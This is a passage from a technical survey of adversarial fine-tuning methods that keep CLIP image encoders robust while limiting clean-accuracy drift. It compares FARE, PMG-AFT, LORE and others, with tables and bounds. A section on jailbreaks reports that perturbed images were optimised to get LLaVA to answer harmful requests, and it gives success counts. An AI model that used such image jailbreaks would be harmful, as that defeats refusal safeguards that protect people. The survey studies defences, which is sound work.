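The teacher helped in two other settings. With visual prompts instead of fine-tuning, it raised clean accuracy from 28.50% to 36.03%. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead of Tiny ImageNet, the complete method's average robust accuracy was 26.06%, 4.71 points above TeCoA's.

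### Errors in the table, and an independent rerun

The clean-accuracy table has the same numbers for Stanford Cars and PCAM, with TeCoA at 37.89% on both and PMG-AFT at 48.24% on both. The CVPR version of Wang and colleagues' paper has the same repetition. The task in PCAM is to tell whether a tissue sample contains a tumour, so guessing gives about 50%, and 37.89% would be oddly low.

The printed averages don't match the printed cells either, which average 45.97% for TeCoA and 55.12% for PMG-AFT. The averages would match if the PCAM values were about 54.2% and 57.7%, close to the original CLIP's 53.40%. The PCAM column therefore most likely contains a copying error, which barely affects the comparison.

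The rerun by Xing and colleagues raises a larger doubt. They also fine-tuned CLIP on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, and tested it on 16 other datasets, including 15 that Wang and colleagues had used. The table gives average clean accuracy on those 15, calculated from each paper's results.

| Network | Wang and colleagues | Xing and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.2% | 64.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.5% | 58.7% |
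| TeCoA | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| PMG-AFT | 56.3% | 44.8% |

PMG-AFT's gain in clean accuracy over TeCoA shrank from 9.4 points to 2.2. Across all 16 of their datasets, Xing and colleagues measured clean accuracy of 42.30% for PMG-AFT, 40.25% for TeCoA and 61.51% for the original CLIP, so PMG-AFT recovered only about a tenth of what TeCoA had lost. The gain in robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 1/255 also shrank, from 5.0 points to 2.2. The gap in clean accuracy was similar after training at 4/255, with 37.58% for PMG-AFT and 35.57% for TeCoA.

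Several differences in procedure may contribute. Xing and colleagues held out a tenth of the Tiny ImageNet training images for evaluation and didn't consult the other datasets, which they describe in a footnote as a departure from the original implementations. If the earlier work used the test datasets to choose its settings, its results would be too favourable. Xing and colleagues also used two attack steps during training instead of ten. Two steps at 1/255 is a common light setting; *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) also uses it, alongside a stronger one with ten steps at 2/255.

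They also found that image preparation strongly affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, whose images are small. This can't fully explain why the papers disagree, because their results also differ widely on datasets with larger images. PMG-AFT's clean accuracy on ImageNet is 56.75% in one paper and 36.12% in the other, and on Food101 it is 66.40% and 36.61%.

The size of the test sets may matter too. Eleven of TeCoA's 16 clean accuracies in the paper by Wang and colleagues match, to two decimals, a whole number of images out of 512, which suggests that they tested on 512 images for many datasets. Chance alone would then shift a single result by about 2 points and the average by much less, so it can't produce a gap of 7 points, but an unrepresentative subset could. On Caltech-101, for example, the original CLIP scores 32.42% in Wang and colleagues' table and 85.66% in Xing and colleagues'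 table.

Both papers find that the teacher helps the student keep more of its accuracy on other datasets but lowers its clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. In the rerun, clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 70.86% for TeCoA to 66.85% for PMG-AFT. Both effects arise because the teacher limits how much the student specialises in the training classes. The rerun is the better guide to the size of the gain, because it kept the test datasets out of model selection and reports ordinary accuracies for the original CLIP throughout.

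### Why logits beat features here

In PMG-AFT, matching class probabilities worked better than matching embeddings, while ARREST did better with embeddings than with logits. The PMG-AFT result is surprising because an embedding contains all the information in the logits.

The labels can't account for the reversal, since both methods train on them. The number of classes may account for part of it. A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten logits, which leave most of the representation free to change, while the 200 scores on Tiny ImageNet fix much more of CLIP's embedding. Matching logits should therefore be more useful for CLIP than for ARREST's classifier. But this doesn't explain why Wang and colleagues found that matching embeddings did harm. With the cosine distance, robust accuracy against ten-step PGD at 1/255 was 24.53%, below the 26.96% of TeCoA, which has no teacher.

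The cosine variant's matching term clearly pulled the student towards the original CLIP. The variant had 6 points more clean accuracy than TeCoA and 2.4 points less robustness, whereas a term too weak to matter would have left the network much as it was without a teacher. The term's strength could be doubted because PMG-AFT's usual weight is 1, while Suzuki and colleagues gave their angular distance a weight of 50. At a weight of 1, an angle of 30° between student and teacher adds only 0.134 to the loss, compared with a label loss of 5.3 for a network that guesses among 200 classes.

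The variant that matched embeddings by L2 distance had a clean accuracy of 38.32%, lower than both TeCoA's and the original CLIP's, which is harder to explain. A weak pull toward the original model should leave accuracy near TeCoA's, and a strong one should bring it near the original CLIP's. CLIP's raw embeddings don't have a length of 1, so the L2 term may have been large enough to disrupt training, and a smaller weight might have fixed the problem.

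The best remaining explanation for the cosine result is the image that the teacher receives. In PMG-AFT, unlike in ARREST, the attack can shift the teacher's embedding. A student that matches the whole embedding then copies the entire shift, while one that matches class probabilities copies only the part that changes the 200 class scores. Copying the entire shift would raise clean accuracy and lower robustness, which is what happened with the cosine variant.

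The rerun by Xing and colleagues adds indirect support. It included FARE, which matches the whole embedding by squared distance but gives the teacher the clean image. FARE kept 51.02% clean accuracy, nearly 9 points more than PMG-AFT, but was less robust, at 20.00% compared with 28.76% against ten-step PGD at 1/255. FARE also uses no labels, so the two methods differ in more than the teacher's input. Giving PMG-AFT's teacher clean images, and changing nothing else, would show whether that input explains the gap in clean accuracy.

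### Matching where the network looks

In *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) describe TGA-ZSR, a method they first presented in 2024. It compares maps of which parts of the image each network uses as evidence for a class, instead of matching logits or whole embeddings.

CLIP's image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each before it combines them into one embedding. For ViT-B/32 there are 49 patches, seven by seven. The text-guided attention map is the product of each patch's vector with the vector of the class name:

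$$A(x) = \phi_g(x)\,\psi(t)^\top$$

$\phi_g(x)$ stands for the patch vectors. A patch that shows part of a dog should have a high value for "dog", and a patch of grass should have a low one. Yu and colleagues enlarge the map of these values to the size of the image and normalise it. They compared the maps for clean and attacked images and found that attacks shift the high values to other parts of the image.

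TGA-ZSR trains on labelled images and adds two matching terms. One compares the student's map for the attacked image with the frozen CLIP's map for the clean image, which should keep the student's map on the right part of the image despite the attack. The other compares the two networks' maps for the clean image, which directly penalises drift on clean inputs to the extent that it shows up in the maps. In both terms the frozen CLIP receives only clean images, as in ARREST, so an attack can't corrupt the target.

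ARREST's test with attention maps gave little benefit, but those maps recorded only how strongly the network responded at each location. A text-guided map also depends on what the network responds to, because the class name selects the relevant direction. However, an attack could still raise the score for "cat" in every patch without changing the map for "dog", so the method needs the label loss to keep the correct class's score highest.

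Copying the teacher's map also copies its mistakes, and Yu and colleagues noticed that the original CLIP sometimes attends to irrelevant parts of the picture. Their newer version, Comp-TGA, is meant to correct the target by computing one map from a text such as "This is a photo of a dog" and another from "This is not a photo of a dog". The second map should highlight the background, so the method reverses it and combines it with the first.

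Yu and colleagues report that TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA improved average robust accuracy across 16 datasets by 9.58% and 11.95%, respectively, over the previous best methods. Their abstract doesn't state the attack or the perturbation limit. The difference between the two versions suggests that a better target helps, but these gains are in robust accuracy, so they don't show how much clean accuracy the maps preserve.

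## Can it work without labels?

A frozen clean teacher can replace class labels, because its embedding of each clean image gives the student a target. For CLIP, this works better than TeCoA, which trains with labels. On datasets outside the training set, it recovers about half of the clean accuracy that TeCoA loses after training at 2/255, and over a third after training at 4/255. Robustness to perturbations up to the size used in training stays about the same.

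### Teachers that learned without labels

Researchers first tried this on encoders trained with self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. SimCLR, a common self-supervised method, makes two altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the encoder to give these versions similar embeddings and to give different images dissimilar ones. To turn the encoder into a classifier, researchers freeze it and train one linear layer on top with labels.

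Early attempts at robust encoders of this kind combined self-supervised and adversarial training in a single stage, which is very slow. If self-supervised learning takes ten times as many passes through the data as ordinary training, and an attack makes each pass take seven times as long, the combination takes about 70 times as long as ordinary training. Running the two stages one after the other takes about 17 times as long.

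Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, therefore split the work into two stages. Their method, DeACL, first trains an encoder with SimCLR and no attacks, then freezes it as the teacher. The student trains on

$$d\big(h_\theta(x),\,t(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here h is the student's embedding, t(x) is the teacher's embedding of the clean image, and d is a loss that falls as the cosine similarity of two embeddings rises. The first term limits how far the student's embeddings of clean images drift from the teacher's. The second is like the matching term in TRADES and pulls the student's embedding of the attacked image toward its own embedding of the clean image, which changes during training. λ is 2. The training attack pushes the student's embedding of the attacked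 image away from t(x).

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DeACL reached 80.17% clean accuracy and 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best single-stage method, AdvCL, reached 80.85% and 42.57%, and took 12.6 GPU-days to train, compared with 0.45 for DeACL.

Self-supervised training usually has to push different images apart, because otherwise the encoder could minimize the loss by giving every image the same embedding. DeACL doesn't need this, since the frozen teacher's embeddings already differ from image to image. When Zhang and colleagues added a term that does this, clean accuracy fell to 72.19% and AutoAttack accuracy to 34.18%. Starting the student from random weights instead of the teacher's lowered both accuracies by only 0.7 points.

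A simpler loss that matches the student's embedding of the attacked image directly to the teacher's did worse than the two-term version. FARE later used this direct matching on CLIP, though with squared distance instead of cosine similarity.

### Why ProFeAT adds a projection head

DeACL did less well on larger networks. In *ProFeAT*, Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) compared it with TRADES, which uses labels, on a WideResNet-34-10. For every method, they froze the encoder, trained a linear layer on clean, labelled images, and tested the result with AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

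| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (with labels) | 85.50% | 51.59% | 59.87% | 25.72% |
| DeACL | 83.83% | 48.85% | 52.92% | 23.82% |
| ProFeAT | 87.62% | 51.95% | 61.08% | 26.81% |

Addepalli and colleagues blame the teacher's original task. A SimCLR teacher is trained to ignore cropping and colour changes, not to tell classes apart, so the features that matter most for its own task dominate its embedding. A student that copies the embedding also prioritises these features, which further weakens the features that separate classes.

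The first test, on CIFAR-100, used no attacks. A SimCLR teacher had 70.85% accuracy, but a student trained to match its embeddings reached only 64.90%, even though the two networks' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.94. When the teacher had been trained with labels, the student nearly matched it, reaching 80.40% against the teacher's 80.86%.

The remedy is a projection head, a small extra network after the encoder. The matching loss applies to the head's output, and only the encoder is kept after training. With a head, the student of the SimCLR teacher reached 73.14%, more than its teacher. The two networks' outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.92 after the head, but their embeddings before it had a similarity of only 0.19. The student could therefore learn from the teacher without copying its embedding. In adversarial training, a head raised clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51%. Accuracy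 under GAMA, an attack whose results come close to AutoAttack's, fell from 24.63% to 24.10%.

In DeACL's experiments, a projection head had the opposite effect, lowering a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.17% to 78.80% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 45.31% to 42.48%. ProFeAT instead freezes the head that the teacher learned with SimCLR and attaches it to both the teacher and the student. It also applies its losses both before and after the head, because applying each loss in only one place left the student either without robustness or with collapsed embeddings. ProFeAT also changes the images more strongly for the student than for the teacher, so the head may not account for the whole gain over DeACL. With the same teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with ProFeAT had 1.6 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than one trained with DeACL, but 1.1 points less AutoAttack accuracy.

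A head works by letting the embedding move far from the teacher's. That is fine if someone then trains a new classifier on the embedding, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo already contain parts trained on CLIP's original vectors. FARE therefore matches the embedding itself to the teacher's.

### How FARE keeps CLIP's embedding

FARE trains the student to minimize the worst-case squared distance between its embedding of an attacked image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. Schlarmann and colleagues designed it to avoid two faults of TeCoA, which depends on ImageNet's class names and doesn't account for the embedding's length.

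They measured how far these faults moved the embeddings, using 500 ImageNet validation images and a 100-step attack at 4/255. The table gives the average squared distance from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image.

| Encoder | Training limit | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
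| TeCoA | 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA moves the embeddings of clean images further than an attack moves FARE's embeddings, even on ImageNet, which TeCoA was trained on. TeCoA's embeddings are fairly stable under attack, but they no longer match the ones that the rest of a larger system was built to use.

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14, the CLIP image encoder that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use, for two epochs on ImageNet without its labels. They used ten PGD steps per image and a perturbation limit of 2/255 or 4/255. Including the update for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, this takes about 28 million forward and backward passes, roughly 0.2% of the 12.8 billion in CLIP's original training (32 epochs over 400 million images).

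A lower learning rate also helps the student stay close to its teacher. In tests on a smaller encoder, ViT-B/32, a rate ten times higher raised ImageNet accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. FARE uses the lower rate. The tests used the same datasets as the final evaluation, which slightly favours FARE, but a choice among four settings is unlikely to explain much of its lead. Replacing squared distance with the sum of absolute differences barely changed the results.

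### How much does the cosine theorem guarantee?

Schlarmann and colleagues need only three steps to prove their bound on how far drift can change a cosine. Let u be the student's embedding of an image, v the teacher's embedding of the same image, and w a text vector scaled to length 1. Then

$$|\cos(u,w)-\cos(v,w)| = \left|\left\langle w,\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\rangle\right| \le \left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\| \le \frac{\|u-v\|+\big|\|v\|-\|u\|\big|}{\|u\|} \le \frac{2\|u-v\|}{\|u\|}$$

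The first inequality holds because the inner product with a unit vector can't exceed the other vector's length. The second comes from adding and subtracting v/‖u‖ and applying the triangle inequality. The third holds because two vectors' lengths differ by at most the distance between them. Swapping u and v gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds applies.

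In practice, the drift can be too large for the theorem to guarantee the same prediction. For FARE trained at 2/255, the average squared drift on clean images was 32.7, a distance of about 5.7. If the teacher's embedding has a length of 20 and the student's is no longer than that, the theorem allows any cosine to change by up to 2 × 5.7/20 = 0.57. In the earlier example of CLIP's classification, the cosines for "dog" and "cat" were 0.30 and 0.25, so a change of this size could easily reverse the prediction. Even with a length of 100, the theorem would allow a change of 0.11, which is larger than the gap between those two cosines.

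To guarantee the prediction in that example, each cosine must change by less than 0.025, since one may fall while the other rises. With a length of 20, the theorem guarantees this only if the drift is below 0.25, or the squared drift below about 0.06. The measured squared drift is roughly 500 times as large. The theorem's bound is about twice as loose as it needs to be here, because a vector of length 20 that moves by 5.7 can turn by at most 17°, which changes a cosine by at most 0.29. Even this tighter bound is far above the 0.025 limit.

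The theorem therefore doesn't explain why FARE's clean accuracy holds up. A more likely reason is that the drift rarely points straight towards the wrong class name. ViT-L/14 embeddings have 768 numbers, and a drift of 5.7 in a random direction has a component of only about 0.2 along any one text vector. For an embedding of length 20, its cosine with that vector changes by about 0.01. Real drift isn't random, so the remaining accuracy has to be measured.

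### Zero-shot accuracy on thirteen datasets

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders on ImageNet and on 13 datasets not used in training. They ran the first two attacks in AutoAttack, with 100 steps each, on 1,000 images per dataset, and measured clean accuracy on all images.

| Encoder and training limit | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
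|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% |

After training at 2/255, TeCoA loses 13.1 points of clean accuracy on the 13 datasets and FARE loses 6.1. After training at 4/255, TeCoA loses 18.9 points and FARE loses 12.0. FARE loses about 7 points less in both cases.

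On ImageNet, TeCoA outperforms FARE in every comparison, on both clean and attacked images, because it trained on the labels of these exact classes. Its clean accuracy can exceed the original CLIP's. FARE trained on the same images without labels, learning only to imitate CLIP on them.

TeCoA also keeps more accuracy than FARE under attacks stronger than those used in training. On the 13 datasets, FARE and TeCoA trained at 2/255 are about equal against attacks at 2/255, but FARE is 6.5 points behind at 4/255. The pattern was the same when Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-B/32 encoders at 1/255. Clean accuracy on the 13 datasets was 60.5% for FARE and 53.1% for TeCoA. Under attack, FARE and TeCoA had 38.0% and 38.2% at 1/255, 20.1% and 26.6% at 2/255, and 2.9% and 9.6% at 4/255. A FARE encoder stays closer to the undefended CLIP, which may be why it loses robustness sooner as attacks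 get stronger.

FARE's 0.5-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255, after training at that limit, comes mostly from PCAM, the tumour dataset. All the robust encoders score about 50% on its clean images, no better than guessing. FARE still scores 50.2% under attack at 4/255, which suggests that it gives nearly every image the same answer, and an attack can rarely change the answers of such a classifier. Without PCAM, the averages at 4/255 are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, but FARE still leads by 3.7 points at 2/255.

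### The collapse on satellite images

Clean accuracy differs widely between datasets, which the average does not show. FARE keeps most of CLIP's accuracy on Stanford Cars, where TeCoA loses a lot, but neither method keeps much on EuroSAT's satellite images.

| Dataset, clean accuracy | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 96.0% |
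| Stanford Cars | 77.9% | 50.1% | 70.5% | 37.9% | 63.8% |
| Flowers | 79.2% | 51.8% | 70.6% | 38.4% | 58.1% |
| EuroSAT | 62.6% | 26.1% | 25.4% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

On EuroSAT, FARE does slightly worse than TeCoA, and at 4/255 it isn't far above the 10% expected from guessing. The teacher only constrains the student near the training images, and ImageNet consists mostly of ground-level photographs of single objects, so nothing in the loss stops the student's embeddings of satellite images from drifting. Car and flower photographs look enough like ImageNet for the constraint to carry over, even though FARE never uses the names of car models or flowers.

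FARE needs no labels, so adding unlabelled satellite images to its training set would be an easy remedy to try. Switching to another set of everyday photographs didn't help. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained FARE on COCO, a set of captioned everyday scenes, in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, clean accuracy on EuroSAT fell from 63.1% to 10.1%.

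### Replacing the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues tested whether the rest of a larger system still works with the new encoder by putting each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 7B and OpenFlamingo 9B and retraining nothing else. The table averages scores from two captioning tests, COCO and Flickr30k, and two question-answering tests, TextVQA and VQAv2. Question answering is scored by accuracy in per cent. Captioning is scored by CIDEr, which compares a caption's wording with captions written by people and can exceed 100, so the averages are useful for comparing encoders but aren't percentages. The attack was a sequence of APGD runs.

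| Encoder and training limit | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
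| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

In LLaVA, FARE does better than TeCoA on clean images and at both attack limits. It recovers 65% of what TeCoA loses on clean images after training at 2/255 and 47% after training at 4/255, both larger shares than in zero-shot classification. In OpenFlamingo, FARE also does better, except, again, when it is trained at 2/255 and tested at 4/255.

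The remaining loss depends on the task. With FARE trained at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2, which has general questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to 68.3%. On TextVQA, where the answer depends on reading text in the image, it fell by about a quarter, from 37.1% to 27.6%. With TeCoA, it fell further, to 20.7%. Reading small letters requires fine detail that a robust encoder learns to ignore.

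The larger LLaVA-1.5 13B gave similar results on clean images. Its average score was 77.8 with the original CLIP, 72.4 and 65.4 with the two FARE encoders, and 62.8 and 55.7 with the two TeCoA encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues didn't attack this model because of the computation required.

These results are better than FARE's training loss would suggest. CLIP's encoder computes one vector for each patch of the image and another, the class token, for the whole image. FARE's loss matches only the class token, while LLaVA uses all the vectors from one layer earlier. Schlarmann and colleagues found that matching all the vectors took more memory and computation without improving the results. Keeping the class token close to its original value therefore seems to keep many of the other vectors close to theirs, though the loss doesn't guarantee it.

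### Hallucinations and jailbreaks

LLaVA sometimes describes objects that aren't in the picture. The POPE benchmark measures this by asking whether a given object is present, and is scored with F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed objects. LLaVA scored 84.5 with the original CLIP encoder, 80.8 and 76.3 with the two FARE encoders, and 75.9 and 72.2 with the two TeCoA encoders. The differences were smaller on science questions that come with a picture, where LLaVA answered 64.5% correctly with CLIP, 63.4% and 62.3% with FARE, and 61.1% and 59.9% with TeCoA. A robust encoder therefore makes LLaVA somewhat more likely to misreport what is in a picture, even without an attack.

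Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, in which an altered image gets the model to answer harmful requests that it should refuse. Schlarmann and colleagues optimised such images against LLaVA with each encoder, then sent 40 harmful requests. The table shows how many succeeded. The TeCoA and FARE encoders were both trained at 4/255.

| Perturbation limit of the image | Original CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
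|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 14 | 16 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

The two methods protect about equally well. Up to 32/255, eight times the training limit, the attack adds almost nothing to the 13 or 14 requests that succeed without it. A robust encoder doesn't reduce that number, because the weakness is in the language model. Protection this far beyond the training limit may also mean that the attack was too weak. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

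### Later methods without class labels

*Sim-CLIP* (2024) also trains without labels, but it has no frozen teacher. One encoder processes both the clean and the attacked image, and training pulls the two embeddings together. The paper reports that this makes LLaVA more robust than earlier robust CLIP encoders do, with gains of up to 7.6 CIDEr points on COCO at 8/255.

Results were more mixed in an outside comparison, *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), which put Sim-CLIP and FARE encoders, both trained at 4/255, into LLaVA and attacked them with APGD. On COCO, FARE scored higher than Sim-CLIP both on clean images (117.3 vs. 106.8) and under attack at 8/255 (18.0 vs. 15.0). But under attack at 4/255, Sim-CLIP was more accurate than FARE on the question-answering tests VQAv2 (31.9% vs. 28.9%), VizWiz (21.8% vs. 18.0%) and OKVQA (21.5% vs. 19.1%).

 

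FARE's higher clean scores are expected, since its target is frozen. When both embeddings come from the network being trained, nothing keeps the clean embedding close to the vectors that LLaVA's other parts were trained on.

Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA around large encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale data, with CLIP's text encoder providing the targets. On COCO, the best of these systems scored 76.6 under attack at 4/255, while FARE scored 35.1. On clean images, FARE scored higher, with 117.3 to the other system's 110.4. Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's limited robustness to its training, which lasts only two epochs to protect CLIP's original abilities. Their alternative isn't a drop-in replacement, because it needs a newly trained LLaVA and an encoder that takes a lot of compute to train.

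Other successors keep FARE's loss and add text. Wang and Zhang, who had also developed PMG-AFT, combine it with image captions in a method called DAFT:

$$L_{\text{DAFT}} = L_{\text{sem}} + \gamma\,\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The first term, $L_{\text{sem}}$, requires the attacked image's embedding to be closer to its own caption than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch, by a cosine margin of 0.2. The second term is FARE's loss, with a weight γ of 0.5. The training attack maximises the sum of the two terms.

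They trained all the methods on COCO at 4/255 and tested them on 11 datasets with the first two attacks of AutoAttack.

| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 26.9% | 16.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1% | 26.5% | 16.8% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 37.7% | 21.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

Adding captions to FARE raises robust accuracy by 1.2 to 1.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.9 points. These differences are small for a test with 1,000 attacked images per dataset. The pattern was the same in LLaVA, where DAFT's average captioning score was 32.7 under attack at 4/255, compared with 30.6 for FARE, and 80.8 on clean images, compared with 82.7 for FARE.

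All 11 datasets in the table were also among the 13 that Schlarmann and colleagues used, so comparing the results gives an estimate of the effect of training on COCO instead of ImageNet. On these datasets, clean accuracy after training at 4/255 fell from 62.6% to 58.3% for FARE, but from 54.6% to 40.4% for TeCoA. COCO has only 80 object categories and less than a tenth as many images as ImageNet. A method that relies on class names does worse when there are few of them, while FARE gets a full embedding as its target for every image. COCO may also be unfair to TeCoA because its pictures usually show several objects, which a single label describes poorly.

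Wang and colleagues also test class labels in place of captions, keeping FARE's term. They report robust accuracy of 26.5% at 2/255, compared with 37.7% for FARE's term alone. This is weak evidence that labels do harm, because the reported averages for classification, captioning and question answering are all identical to PMG-AFT's. These are probably PMG-AFT's results, and PMG-AFT matches class probabilities instead of embeddings.

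*Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also uses text to guide training. *Robustness in Both Domains* focuses on CLIP's text encoder, which FARE does not defend. LORE keeps FARE's label-free loss and adds an explicit limit on drift from the original model.

Most of the evidence from complete systems comes from old models. DAFT's tests in 2026 still used LLaVA-1.5 7B, a 2023 model with a frozen CLIP encoder. Developers of some newer systems fine-tune the image encoder too, so the original CLIP would be the wrong teacher for those systems. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after such a system is complete, but they tested only systems with a frozen encoder.

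## Does a separate limit on clean-input drift recover more accuracy?

LORE adds a limit on clean-input drift to FARE's loss. In tests by Khodabandeh and colleagues with training perturbation limits of 1/255 to 4/255, LORE kept 0.5 to 5.5 points more clean accuracy than FARE on datasets outside the training set, and it was also more robust. It is unclear how much of these gains comes from the drift limit, because LORE also updated the encoder five times as often.

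### How FARE loses accuracy early

FARE's loss limits drift only indirectly. The squared drift can't exceed the worst-case squared distance L, but L is very large at the start of fine-tuning. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked the original ViT-L/14 at 4/255, the average squared distance was 903.8. Suppose an update lowers this to 600 but moves the clean embeddings by a squared distance of 100. The loss still falls by about a third, because it is computed only on the attacked image. The loss constrains the drift tightly only once L is small.

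Khodabandeh and colleagues tracked the clean accuracy of CLIP encoders during training with FARE's loss on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy was unstable early in training and dropped sharply, most of all at perturbation limits of 8/255 and 10/255. The distance between the student's and the teacher's clean embeddings also grew more at larger limits. Khodabandeh and colleagues think that training can then settle in a poor solution that has lost much of what CLIP had learned. For example, a ViT-B/16 trained with FARE at 8/255 ended with 26.5% clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 70.4% at 2/255.

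### Why a fixed weight didn't solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to penalise the drift directly:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) + \lambda\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

Khodabandeh and colleagues tried weights λ from 0 to 1 at a training limit of 2/255. A larger λ preserved more clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness. At similar clean accuracy, LORE was more robust.

A fixed weight on the drift penalty has to work throughout training. At the start, the drift and the gradient of its square are both zero, so the penalty hardly resists the first large updates. Later, it keeps pulling the student towards the original model, which has no robustness, even when drift no longer threatens the clean predictions. These problems come from how training unfolds. If training always found the best network and the trade-off were mathematically well behaved, a suitable fixed weight would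 give the same result as a limit on the average drift.

A clean term with a fixed weight can still be better than none. DeACL, which also penalises drift with a fixed weight, did better on CIFAR-10 than directly matching the attacked embedding to the teacher's.

### How LORE adjusts the weight

LORE requires the squared drift of each image to stay below ρ times the squared length of the teacher's embedding. If the teacher embedding is (3, 4), its squared length is 25, so with ρ = 0.1 the squared drift must stay below 2.5. A student embedding of (3.3, 3.9) has a squared drift of 0.10, which is within the limit. A student embedding of (4.5, 4.9) has a squared drift of 3.06, which exceeds the limit.

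A standard way to train under such a limit is to turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_{\omega}\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x) + \lambda_\omega(x)\big(\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2 - \rho\,\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2^2\big)\Big]$$

λ_ω(x) is the multiplier for image x, and a small network with weights ω computes it. The inner bracket is positive when an image breaks the limit and negative when it doesn't. Maximising over ω therefore raises the multiplier for images that have drifted too far and lowers it for the others. The term with ρ doesn't depend on the encoder's weights θ, so it has no direct effect on the encoder's update. Each update is the same as with a fixed-weight penalty, except that the weight varies between images and over time.

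The small network has two layers and takes the teacher's embedding of the image as its input, which FARE's loss needs anyway. Its last step, the softplus function log(1 + eᶻ), keeps the multiplier positive. For each batch, LORE does the following:

1. Attack the images with ten PGD steps that maximise the distance from the teacher's clean embeddings.
2. Update the encoder five times on the clean images and these same attacked images.
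3. Update the small network once, according to how far the clean embeddings still are from the limit.

ARREST also sets a threshold for each image, but it replaces the attack with random noise when the drift is too large. LORE keeps the attack and increases the penalty for drifting from the teacher. Its threshold is also tighter, because at ρ = 0.1 an embedding can turn by at most 18°, compared with 30° in ARREST.

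LORE doesn't prevent the early drift entirely. At larger perturbation limits, its clean embeddings also drifted at first, but they came back within the drift limit as training went on, while FARE's didn't reliably do so.

Khodabandeh and colleagues also replaced the small network with a single adjustable multiplier for all images. A single multiplier can limit only the average drift, so some images may still drift far. Clean accuracy was about the same with either version, so the gain in clean accuracy doesn't seem to depend on giving each image its own weight. Robust accuracy was clearly higher with the small network.

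### What the guarantee allows

If an image meets the limit, its cosine with any text vector w changes by at most 2√ρ:

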